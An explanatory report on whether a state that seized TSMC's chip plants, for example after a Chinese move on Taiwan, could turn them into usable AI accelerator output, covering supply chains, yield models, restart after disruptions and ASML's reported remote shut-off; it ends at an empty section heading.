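# Would seizing foreign chip plants add usable AI compute?

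## What a seizure transfers and what an AI chip needs

AI accelerators are processors built for training and running AI models. American companies design most of the leading ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, mostly at plants in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan and has vowed to take control of it, by force if necessary. Officials and analysts have therefore asked what would happen to TSMC's plants in a war, and whether a state that seized them would also gain a supply of accelerators.

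Seizing a chip plant, or fab, means taking control of it against its owner's will. A state could acquire a fab without restoring its output, or restore its output without adding usable compute. It has acquired the fab when it holds the site and gives the orders there. It has restored output when the fab again produces finished wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in roughly the old numbers and quality. It has added usable compute only when working accelerators, with memory attached, are running in a data centre.

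To add compute, the seizing state must also end up with more of these accelerators than it would have had otherwise. China, which might seize TSMC's fabs, is also a TSMC customer. Companies headquartered in China accounted for 9% of TSMC's net revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report. US export controls keep the best AI processors out of those orders, but China would lose the chips it does buy if the fabs stopped, and restored production would first have to make up that loss.

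### From a design to a data centre

Making an accelerator begins far from Taiwan. Nvidia, an American company that has no fabs, designs its Blackwell processors with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens of Germany. The engineers design each chip for one manufacturer's process at one node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as 4 nm and 3 nm once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now little more than labels.

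TSMC gives its customers design kits, which are files that describe how its transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. By 2025 it had provided around 4,000 of these kits and more than 58,000 supporting technology files. A layout drawn for TSMC's 4 nm process can't be manufactured in a Samsung or Intel fab without extensive redesign. TSMC promised in 1987 not to compete with its customers, and it has never designed or sold a chip under its own name. Anyone who seized the company would therefore get a manufacturer without an accelerator design team.

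TSMC turns the finished design into a set of masks, patterned plates that each print one layer of the chip. It buys blank wafers, usually 300 mm across, from suppliers such as Shin-Etsu of Japan. Machines then lay a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist), print a pattern through a mask and etch the film to match. They repeat this cycle for hundreds of steps over months. The process recipe is the full sequence of steps and machine settings.

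Lithography machines print the patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The OECD's *The chip landscape* treats access to EUV machines as a requirement for any node of 5 nm or below, the range that includes current AI accelerators. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the films. A handful of mostly Japanese firms supply the photoresists and speciality chemicals, according to *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a study of how China might take over Taiwan's chip industry.

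Electrical tests then separate the working dies, the individual chips on the wafer, from the defective ones. The share that works is the yield. A working die is not yet an accelerator, because it needs very fast access to more data than it can store. Advanced packaging solves this by joining one or more processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single module. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the dies and the memory sit side by side on a thin layer of wiring. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Packaging requires its own machines and has its own capacity limits. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's targets as 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 125,000 a month for CoWoS. After final tests, contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the modules in servers, and a data centre supplies electricity,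 cooling and network connections.

TSMC's sites in Taiwan cover the middle of the supply chain, from the masks to the packaged module. The processor designs, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and most of the critical machines come from the United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States is the country most likely to organise an embargo, and the other three are its allies.

### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

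Published figures for Taiwan's or TSMC's market share range from 40% to 97%, largely because they measure different things. The lowest is TSMC's own figure of 40% for what it calls Foundry 2.0, a category that includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies like Intel that manufacture their own designs.

Foundries are firms that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares cover both old and new processes, but TSMC earned 74% of its 2025 wafer revenue from newer nodes, those of 7 nm and below.

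Capacity is a better measure than revenue of what a captor would seize. According to the OECD, in September 2025 Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month of logic chips below 20 nm, compared with 0.84 million for the United States and 0.39 million for China. These figures are in 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of 300 mm wafers. The OECD warns that its data are incomplete, and 20 nm is a generous threshold for "advanced" chips. TrendForce estimates for 2023, as reported by Evertiq, use a stricter threshold and give Taiwan 68% of world foundry capacity at 16/14 nm and better, and nearly 80% in the generations that use EUV.

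The figure most often given for Taiwan's share is 90%. In *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation from February 2026, Mickle uses it for the world's high-end chips and calls the 97% that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited at Davos a slight overstatement. Across these estimates, Taiwan's share rises as the definition of the leading edge narrows.

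According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC released its first. But those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) considered TSMC the only company producing the chips behind frontier AI models at the necessary scale and precision. TrendForce describes TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines as fully booked.

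Advanced chip production is slowly expanding in the United States. TSMC's first fab in Arizona began volume production at 4 nm in late 2024, and a TrendForce forecast carried by SemiMedia puts the US share of advanced capacity at about 28% by 2030. As of April 2026, though, chips made in America still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

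### Forms of seizure

**Military capture** would give the invader whatever is at the plants, including machines, stocks of chemicals, unfinished wafers, any computers with process recipes still on them, and employees who had not left. Much of TSMC's know-how is written down, with 656,387 trade secrets registered by its staff between 2013 and 2025, by the company's own count. But having the files would not give the invader the skill to use them. The invader would also not get TSMC's contracts with ASML or Nvidia, the export licences that let foreign parts into Taiwan, or the subsidiaries in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Invasion is the most discussed form of seizure, but it may not be imminent. According to a US intelligence community assessment quoted by The Straits Times in April 2026, Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027.

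**Nationalisation** transfers legal title, but a state can nationalise only property under its jurisdiction. Beijing would need to control Taiwan before it could nationalise the fabs there, and a decree would then add little to the physical control its soldiers already had. A government that nationalises a plant in its own territory can take it over undamaged and with its workforce in place. Foreign courts may still refuse to recognise the new owner, and foreign suppliers remain subject to their own governments' export rules.

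**A court or ministerial order** is narrower. It can remove managers or forbid them to move equipment and know-how abroad, but the owner keeps the shares. In September 2025 the Dutch government took such powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen, and a court soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. Neither the government nor the court could enforce its orders at Nexperia's large packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

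**A coerced share purchase** would, on paper, transfer the most. Collins and Erickson imagine Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in 2027 that frighten off shipping and cut TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed buyers then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises safe passage for ships and aircraft once the deal closes. The company keeps its contracts, staff and foreign subsidiaries, and the buyers gain control of them without soldiers entering a fab.

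Much then depends on whether the suppliers' governments would treat the new TSMC as an enemy. Collins and Erickson find it very plausible that they would not, because an embargo would badly hurt their own economies, and cite Washington's reluctance to sanction Russian oil. TSMC's accounts support the worry. Customers headquartered in North America provided 75% of its revenue in 2025, and an embargo on the fabs would cut them off from their supplier.

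Collins and Erickson identify several ways the purchase could fail. Taiwan could give its government a "golden share", with a veto over any takeover. American authorities could try to void the sale, and would have some leverage because US-domiciled investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taiwan when the two were writing. Employees might refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control, or might work badly, and small lapses ruin wafers. Collins and Erickson consider the whole scenario improbable, but of all the forms of seizure, a purchase would do the least to break the links that production depends on.

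**Taking over foreign-owned plants on a country's own soil** requires neither an invasion nor a purchase. China could quickly occupy TSMC's fabs in Shanghai and Nanjing, but it would gain only processes of 16 nm and older, several generations behind those used for accelerators, because TSMC keeps its newest technology in Taiwan. Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* describes a flow of staff between TSMC's Chinese plants and leading Chinese chip firms, so some of the plants' expertise is already moving. The United States would gain much more by taking over TSMC's Arizona site, whose 4 nm process is good enough for Nvidia's processors, but it would have to find somewhere other than Taiwan to package them.

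### Whether a captor could run the plants

The best-known denial came from Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, in an interview that CNN (2022) broadcast on 31 July. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said. He said a Chinese invasion would make the factory "non-operable" because it depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering diagnosis. When the host, Fareed Zakaria, suggested that the Chinese would find they had taken over nothing, Liu agreed.

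Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, took the same position on 12 October 2022, according to Taiwan News, when lawmakers asked him about American contingency plans for TSMC's engineers. Some former US officials at the time also wanted Washington to threaten to destroy the fabs. Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war* reports that Chen called demolition unnecessary because the United States and its partners could stop production by withholding equipment and components, leaving China with fabs that couldn't make chips.

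Liu and Chen both had an interest in being believed. Taiwan is safer if Beijing expects to gain nothing from the fabs, and Chen also wanted to quiet talk of blowing them up. But the mechanism they described is real, and part of it could be seen that same week. After new US export rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped supplying certain tools to Chinese chip makers and began withdrawing their staff from the memory maker YMTC's fabs, Tom's Hardware reported. Suppliers can evidently leave within days, but neither Liu nor Chen said how long a fab would keep working after they left.

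Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a Chinese government think tank, told a forum in Beijing on 30 May 2022 that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan. "We must seize TSMC," she said, in The Japan Times's translation (2022). She was concerned about the security of China's supply chains, which Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar* quotes her as wanting "under control". Sanctions that severe would already have stopped foreign suppliers from serving China, so the captured fabs would start without them. But a government already under such sanctions would also have less to fear from further ones.

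The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* reports the argument that a seizure could solve China's chip shortage at once, and rejects it for much the same reasons as Liu. The fabs need continued access to American and allied technology, which the United States "would presumably refuse" to provide. Refusal is a safe assumption after an invasion, but much less safe after a share purchase.

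China might also have reason to target the fabs even if it could not run them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the AI race gives Beijing a reason to cut off America's supply of chips, and idle fabs would serve that purpose. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the opposite possibility, that dependence on ASML's machines may help to deter a war over Taiwan.

Liu left a little room for doubt. When Zakaria later asked why no one else could make the chips that TSMC makes, mentioning 7 nm in particular, Liu answered, "Well, they can, just a few years later." He was talking about competitors who build their own fabs and can buy at least some of their machines and parts abroad. A captor would start with the installed machines and perhaps some of the people who ran them, but without most of the suppliers. It is hard to tell from Liu's remark alone whether a captor would need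 more or less time than those competitors.

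## How wafer output becomes usable compute

A short formula connects the wafers that leave a fab with the number of working accelerators:

Accelerators per month = P × min(W × N × Y / d, H / h, K)

The fab finishes W wafers a month, each with N dies, and Y is the yield, so W × N × Y is the monthly supply of working dies. Each accelerator uses d dies and h HBM stacks, and H stacks are available each month. The packaging lines can assemble K modules, and P, the packaging yield, is the share of those modules that work. "Min" means the smallest of the three amounts in the brackets.

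An AI accelerator needs processor dies, memory and packaging, and none of these can replace another, so the input in shortest supply limits how many accelerators can be built. A die without memory or a place on the packaging line stays in storage. If memory is short, doubling the output of processor wafers adds no accelerators.

The scarcest input can change within months. In January 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said cloud companies had told him that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck and that he should solve that first. By July, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Test machines were also in short supply, so K has to cover testing as well as assembly.

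The formula counts monthly flows, but a stockpile can cover a shortfall for a time. Huawei, the Chinese company behind the Ascend accelerators, obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei's Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. A captor could use finished dies found at TSMC's sites in the same way, if it had the memory and the packaging.

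P is outside the brackets because when a module fails, its good dies and memory are usually lost too. TSMC's CoWoS yields exceed 98%, according to *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium*. A module with two processor dies and eight memory stacks has ten parts to attach. If each attachment succeeds 99.8% of the time, 98% of the modules work, but at 98% per attachment, only 82% do. This calculation is simplified, and *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, warns that plain multiplication does not capture the more complex assembly of such modules.

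The formula leaves out data centres, which can also limit the total. Wei said in July that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory.

### Yield and the size of the die

A processor die of 800 mm² is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², equal to the area of 88 such dies. Because rectangular dies cannot completely fill a circular wafer, the usual edge correction, π × 300 / √(2 × 800), subtracts about 24, leaving about 64 dies per wafer.

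Some of the 64 will not work. A particle can short two wires, a splash of photoresist can block a pattern, and a pinhole can open in an insulating film. The defect density, D, is the average number of such faults per square centimetre, counting only those that make a circuit fail.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land at random and that one is enough to ruin a die. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Berkeley, derives it in a few steps. Call the area of the die A and the area of the wafer B. The wafer then has D × B defects on average. Each of them misses a particular die with probability 1 − A/B, so they all miss it with probability (1 − A/B) raised to the power D × B. When the wafer is much larger than the die, this comes very close to

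Y = exp(−A × D)

This is the Poisson model. A × D is the average number of defects per die, and Y is the chance that a die has none. With 8 cm² dies and 0.1 defects per cm², the average is 0.8 and the yield is 45%.

If defect density rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cm², an 800 mm² accelerator die has four defects on average, and its yield drops to about 2%. The yield of a 100 mm² phone chip falls only from about 90% to 61%. News that a captured fab was shipping phone chips again would therefore be weak evidence that it could make accelerators. Even in peacetime, low yields on large AI dies are one reason China's SMIC gave them only a small part of its advanced capacity, according to Patel and colleagues.

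Suppose the fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month and each accelerator needs two dies. Before packaging losses, the fab would make enough dies for 6,000 accelerators a month at the higher defect density and roughly 144,000 at the lower one.

Limited memory supply can erase most of that difference. Suppose 160,000 HBM stacks arrive each month and each accelerator takes eight, about the number that Patel and colleagues' figures imply for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Even at the good yield, output can't exceed 20,000 accelerators a month, and a 98% packaging yield reduces this to 19,600. The fab would need only about 1,400 of its 10,000 wafers to supply the dies.

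A captor with many wafers and little memory could therefore tolerate a very poor yield. Even at 2%, about 34,000 wafers a month would provide dies for 20,000 accelerators. Those wafers are about a fifth of the 165,000 a month that TSMC is aiming for at 3 nm. However, each working die would take about 25 times as much material and machine time as at the good yield.

### Why yield may fall less than the simple model predicts

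The 2% figure is also probably too low. Leachman finds the Poisson model accurate for dies up to 0.25 cm² and averages below one defect per die. An 8 cm² die averaging four defects is far outside both limits. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the model's predictions for large chips "badly pessimistic".

Defects on a wafer cluster. A second defect in a chip that is already ruined does no further harm, so the same number of defects spoils fewer chips when they fall close together. UMBC's *Economics*, a lecture on chip testing, gives the example of a 22-chip wafer on which 12 chips work if the defects are scattered and 17 work if they are clustered.

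B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs was the first to deal with this by letting the defect density itself vary and averaging the Poisson yield over its possible values. If the density follows a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the average is

Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

This is the negative binomial model, which the American chip industry adopted in its 1997 technology roadmap, according to Semiconductor Digest. The cluster parameter, α, is small when defects cluster strongly, and as it grows, the formula approaches the Poisson model. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors. Those chips were made on much older processes, though, and engineers have to fit the value to each process.

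With α at 2, the yield of the 800 mm² die is 51% at 0.1 defects per cm² and 11% at 0.5. At the higher defect density, this value of α means the fab could supply dies for about 36,000 accelerators a month instead of 6,000. Since memory limits output to 20,000 in the example, the fivefold rise in defects would not reduce accelerator output.

Chip companies reduce the loss further by selling partly disabled dies. An AI processor consists largely of copies of the same computing block, and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty copy and still sell the chip. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 such blocks, of which the main server version uses 132, leaving 12 spare. As a rough illustration, suppose that the blocks fill half of the 800 mm² die and that the spares can cover any defects among them. Only the other half then has to be free of defects, and even the Poisson model gives a yield of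 67% at the lower defect density and 14% at the higher one.

A government short of compute could accept dies with more blocks switched off than Nvidia allows. It could also use slow dies. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* describes dies that have no defect but miss their specified speed because their transistors vary too much, and some of these would work at a lower speed. Accelerators made from either kind of die would each do less work, so counting them would overstate the compute gained.

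Smaller dies are another remedy. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether Chinese companies could reach reasonable yields by combining smaller dies through advanced packaging. In the example, eight dies of 200 mm² could replace the two large ones. About 306 of them fit on a wafer, and 37% would work at the higher defect density. That is enough for about 141,000 accelerators a month, nearly as many as the large dies would give at a fifth of that defect density. But this requires a new design and new masks, and each module has more parts to attach. It would not help a captor trying to print Nvidia's existing layouts.

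The table compares these cases for 10,000 wafers a month, before any limit from memory or packaging.

| Assumption | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Accelerators | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson model, two 800 mm² dies | 45% | 144,000 | 2% | 6,000 |
| Clustered defects (α = 2) | 51% | 163,000 | 11% | 36,000 |
| Half of each die in blocks with spares | 67% | 215,000 | 14% | 43,000 |
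| Eight 200 mm² dies | 82% | 313,000 | 37% | 141,000 |

These remedies do little about faults that affect every die in the same way, such as a badly calibrated machine or a wrong recipe. Leachman calls the resulting losses systematic and represents them with a separate factor that multiplies the random yield. In 2002 and 2003, he and C. Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five companies for the industry consortium International Sematech. Systematic losses exceeded random losses in eight of the eleven products for which he lists both.

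A captor running unfamiliar machines without their suppliers' help seems likely to cause many systematic faults. But these faults often leave a pattern, such as a ring of dead dies or one bad batch, and Leachman reports that engineers can usually correct them faster than they can reduce the background level of random defects.

### Small losses over a thousand steps

Each step adds defects. In the Poisson model, the defect densities of the steps add up, so their yields multiply. If a process has 1,000 steps and each ruins 0.01% of the dies, 90% still work at the end. If each ruins 0.1%, only 37% do.

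The 800 mm² die tolerates less error because of its size. Over 1,000 equal steps, its 45% yield corresponds to 99.92% per step, and its 2% yield to 99.60%. A drop of about a third of a percentage point at each step is therefore enough to turn a fab that makes accelerators in quantity into one that makes almost none.

Losses can also be concentrated in a single step. If one step ruins half of the dies, it halves the fab's output no matter how well the other 999 steps go, and if nobody can carry out a step, production stops. Losing one type of machine or one chemical can therefore matter as much as a general decline in quality.

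Leachman lists mishandling, skipping a step and processing a wafer twice among the errors that destroy whole wafers. He counts these losses separately, as line yield. They reduce W in the formula because W includes only finished wafers. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers and breaks or scraps a tenth of them has 9,000 left for die testing.

### Months between a correction and its result

Engineers can raise a poor yield, but they have to wait to see whether a change has worked. Ishimaru, in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, puts the cycle time, which is the time from starting a wafer to finishing it, at nearly six months for advanced logic chips. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reports a more recent figure of 120 days for a typical 2 nm process. Both figures come from Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that hopes to win customers by being faster, so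 it has a reason to make the rest of the industry look slow.

If each wafer takes 120 days to make, a fab that finishes 10,000 a month has about 40,000 in progress. If a machine near the start of the line develops a fault that only the final electrical test reveals, most of those wafers will have passed through the machine before the fault is found.

Fabs shorten the delay by inspecting samples between steps. According to Leachman, this works better for particles than for other faults, such as small variations within a die, which engineers may find only by taking failed chips apart. One company in his survey told him that it works on the problems it can see.

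A fab can also try several settings at once on different wafers, so a four-month cycle time does not limit it to three corrections a year. But Leachman found that many losses became visible only after engineers had dealt with bigger ones. Part of the work therefore has to happen in sequence, and each round can take weeks or months.

The Sematech survey shows how long this took on older processes for companies that could get help from their suppliers. For a chip of 0.5 cm², the fastest companies needed 16 months from the first wafer to cut losses to 50% at the 350 nm node, and 24 months at 180 nm. At 180 nm, the average fab reduced its remaining losses by 6.5% a month, which halves them in about ten months. Individual fabs ranged from 2% to 12% a month.

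More recent figures are less detailed. Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time from handing over a finished design to reaching a commercial yield at about a year for advanced nodes, compared with three to six months for mature ones. Rapidus wants to return to the shorter period by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. According to Rapidus (2025), engineers adjust the process for a single wafer, inspect the result and, if it is good, apply the change to later wafers. The company is also aiming for a cycle time of 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, but does not plan mass production until 2027.

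TSMC shows how its defect densities fall over time but doesn't give the values. *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (Tom's Hardware) describes a TSMC chart that covers the 7, 5 and 3 nm families from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Defect density fell substantially in all three, fastest at 5 nm and more gradually at 7 nm. Two quarters before mass production, the 2 nm process had a lower defect density than the earlier families had at that stage. *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the 2 nm process entered mass production in the last quarter of 2025 and that, according to TSMC, its yield has improved faster than that of 3 nm.

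These curves have no absolute values, so they can't confirm that 0.1 defects per cm² is the right figure for a TSMC fab today. Leachman does report defect densities for his eleven products, which were made on 130 to 350 nm processes, and they range from 0.06 to 1.44 per cm². Both densities in the worked example fall within that range, but the fabs he studied made much simpler chips.

TSMC says it learns faster when it produces large volumes and a variety of products on the same process, because both help engineers find faults sooner. A captor would probably have lower volume and less variety, since material shortages could limit the number of wafers and foreign customers might stop sending designs.

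A captor would not, however, have to develop the process from scratch. In January 2026, after about a year of volume production at TSMC's first Arizona fab, Wei described its yield and defect density as almost equal to Taiwan's. TSMC achieved this with its own engineers and willing suppliers, so the case is better evidence about copying a mature process than about seizing one. A captor would at least have the process in its original building, along with tens of thousands of wafers at every stage of completion. If those wafers survived the shutdown, those nearest completion could provide test results within days of a restart.

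## Damage, disabled machines and restarting a plant

Fabs run around the clock, partly because the machines are so expensive, as Taiwan News reports, and partly because stopping them does damage. A car factory, by contrast, can stop overnight with half-built cars on the line and resume in the morning. How much damage a fab suffers depends on how suddenly it stops and who is there to repair it.

### Why a fab cannot simply resume

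Fans constantly push filtered air through a fab's cleanroom. If they stop, dust settles on the machines and exposed wafers. Many of the machines that deposit and etch films work in a vacuum. When their pumps stop, air and moisture leak in and react with residues on the chamber walls, and those residues can later flake onto wafers. Engineers then have to clean the chamber, pump it down again and run test wafers before resuming production.

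Temperature matters because each layer has to line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, so a 300 mm wafer that warms by one degree becomes nearly 800 nm wider. Lithography machines can measure and correct much of this expansion, but only when their optics and moving parts are at a steady temperature and engineers have calibrated them.

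Whether an unfinished wafer survives a shutdown depends on which step it has reached. If the power fails during etching, the pattern comes out at the wrong depth, and engineers can't put the etched material back. Freshly cleaned silicon and bare copper react with air, and photoresist changes over time, so engineers set time limits between certain steps. A wafer covered by a stable film keeps much longer. If production stops between printing and etching, engineers can often strip the photoresist and print the layer again.

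A fab that has warning can therefore save much more than one that stops suddenly. Its staff can hold back new wafers, move unfinished ones to safe points and shut the machines down in order. Samsung began limiting new wafers in May 2026, before a planned 18-day strike by about 43,000 employees, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung готовится приостановить производство памяти*, a Russian summary of Korean press reports. Automation could keep some lines running at a minimal rate, but the machines still needed people. Emptying a fab would take as long as processing a wafer, about four months for an advanced chip, and an invasion is unlikely to come with that much warning.

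### Earthquakes, storms and power cuts

The magnitude 7.2 earthquake that struck Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast, on 3 April 2024 disrupted TSMC only mildly. More than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. The fabs never lost power, and the buildings and EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC had to scrap some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

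TSMC also had help from its suppliers, whom C.C. Wei thanked along with employees for the recovery, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* cites industry insiders who said that lithography machines take longer to recover than other equipment because the fab has to calibrate them together with the suppliers.

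Earthquakes in January 2025 cost TSMC NT$5.3 billion after insurance, compared with NT$3 billion in 2024. TrendForce, citing Taiwanese press reports, said supply-chain sources estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 wafers were damaged in Fab 18, one of the newer plants, and more than 30,000 in the older Fab 14. Dividing the 2025 loss by these estimates gives less than US$3,000 a wafer, far below the price of an advanced one. Either insurance covered most of the damage, or TSMC saved many of the wafers, or the estimates are too high.

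Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, was stopped for much longer. A winter storm in mid-February 2021 cut power and water across the state, and the authorities ordered chip makers to halt production (Kim, 2021, *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*). The plant was back at 90% of its output on 31 March. The recovery took far longer than the outage itself, according to DatacenterDynamics.

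However, a Samsung executive told investors that the authorities had announced the outage beforehand, so the company had time to prepare and recovered sooner than it expected, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. The plant also used older processes, from 14 to 65 nm (SamMobile, 2021). A leading-edge fab has more steps to bring back under control and, for the same monthly output, more unfinished wafers to lose.

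A short power cut can stop a plant for weeks. On 15 June 2019 the electricity failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi, Japan, where Toshiba's memory business and the American company Western Digital shared a group of flash-memory fabs. Western Digital did not expect normal operation to resume until mid-July. TSMC tells investors that power outages, dips and surges have interrupted its fabs too, but it gives no figures.

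Physical destruction is harder to recover from. In mid-October 2026 an explosion at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel killed two people and closed the whole plant. Intel expected to restart after about two weeks but gave no date for full production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* (2026). It was still working out which unfinished wafers were usable, and it expected the two-week stop to reduce shipments for two quarters. Recovery took longer after a fire on 20 July 2026 at a GlobalWafers plant in Novara, Italy, which makes blank wafers. Eight weeks later the company had resumed only part of its operations, slightly ahead of its schedule, according to Chen's *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production* (2026).

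| Interruption | Loss | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, June 2019: 13-minute power cut | About 6 exabytes of flash memory (Western Digital's share) | About a month, as expected at the time | Western Digital |
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021: announced power and water outage | 71,000 wafers affected; 300 to 400 billion won (US$270 to 360 million) | 90% of output after about six weeks | Kim; DatacenterDynamics |
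| TSMC, Taiwan, April 2024: earthquake without power loss | Number of wafers undisclosed; NT$3 billion (US$92 million) after insurance | All machines within three days | Insider Monkey; TrendForce |
| Intel, Israel, October 2026: explosion | Number of wafers undisclosed; about US$600 million in revenue | Restart after about two weeks, no date for full output | Tom's Hardware |

A seized fab of the same size and complexity would take at least this long to restart. In every case here, the owner wanted the plant running again, the staff knew the machines, and suppliers could send parts and engineers. After an invasion, a fab might go weeks without power or staff before anyone tried to restart it, and some of the people who knew its settings might have left. TSMC's three days are an especially poor guide because its fabs kept their electricity. Austin is a closer comparison, but its staff had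 warning and shut the plant down themselves.

A captor could get its first wafers sooner by restarting a few lines and leaving the rest idle. It might also accept losses that a company would not. To make large AI dies, though, it would also need to bring defect density back to its earlier level, which TSMC's count of restarted machines and Samsung's output figures don't measure.

### What is known about remote shut-off

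A captor might take a fab undamaged but find its EUV machines disabled. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. The most important claims come from unnamed sources. According to the version in the Taipei Times (2024), two of them said US officials had raised the danger of an attack with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion.

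ASML, TSMC and the Dutch foreign trade ministry declined to comment. *The Register* wrote in *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) that it was unclear how a shut-off would work. TNW (2024) thought ASML's software likely contained such a function, but this was a guess based on the company's general description of the software.

Two days after the first reports, Wu Cheng-wen, who had just become Taiwan's technology minister, told a lawmaker that "it can be done", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). But he was talking about remotely shutting off any machine connected to the internet. He did not say that he had seen ASML's system or that Taiwan had a plan to use it.

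In 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked ASML whether one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it and sent officials in Washington a document about its fleet. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that the document lists 314 machines in use and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. In the document, ASML also says that it can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behaviour or lost connection, and that customers can't move a machine without its help. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* also reports that ASML monitors the machines online.

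ASML was trying to show that it had not lost a machine, so it had reason to stress how closely it monitors its machines. Its statements make the 2024 reports more plausible, because monitoring machines online means ASML already has a link to them. But that link may not let ASML stop a machine, and the company has not publicly confirmed that it can. The connection might also fail early in a war.

Someone would still have to decide to use a shut-off, which might be easy after an open invasion. But during a blockade, or after a share purchase that left TSMC's contracts in place, the fabs would still be supplying Nvidia, Apple and TSMC's other customers, and a shut-off would end that supply. None of the reports says who would decide, or whether a captor could restart a machine without ASML.

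A shut-off would deny the captor months of production if the machines could run that long without ASML, but it would add little if they would fail within days anyway. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Frans-Paul van der Putten of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, told IO+ that the machines don't function unless ASML maintains them, and IO+ concluded that nobody needs a stop button. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) write in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that possessing an EUV machine does not bring the skill to run and maintain it.

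The reported shut-off covers only EUV machines. Without them, a captor could not run TSMC's processes for current accelerators, but it would still have DUV machines and the production lines for 7 nm and older chips. According to The Economist, Chinese companies already use DUV machines to print logic chips below 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and causes more errors. TSMC's DUV machines could therefore add to this kind of production if the captor could keep them running.

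### The proposal to destroy the fabs

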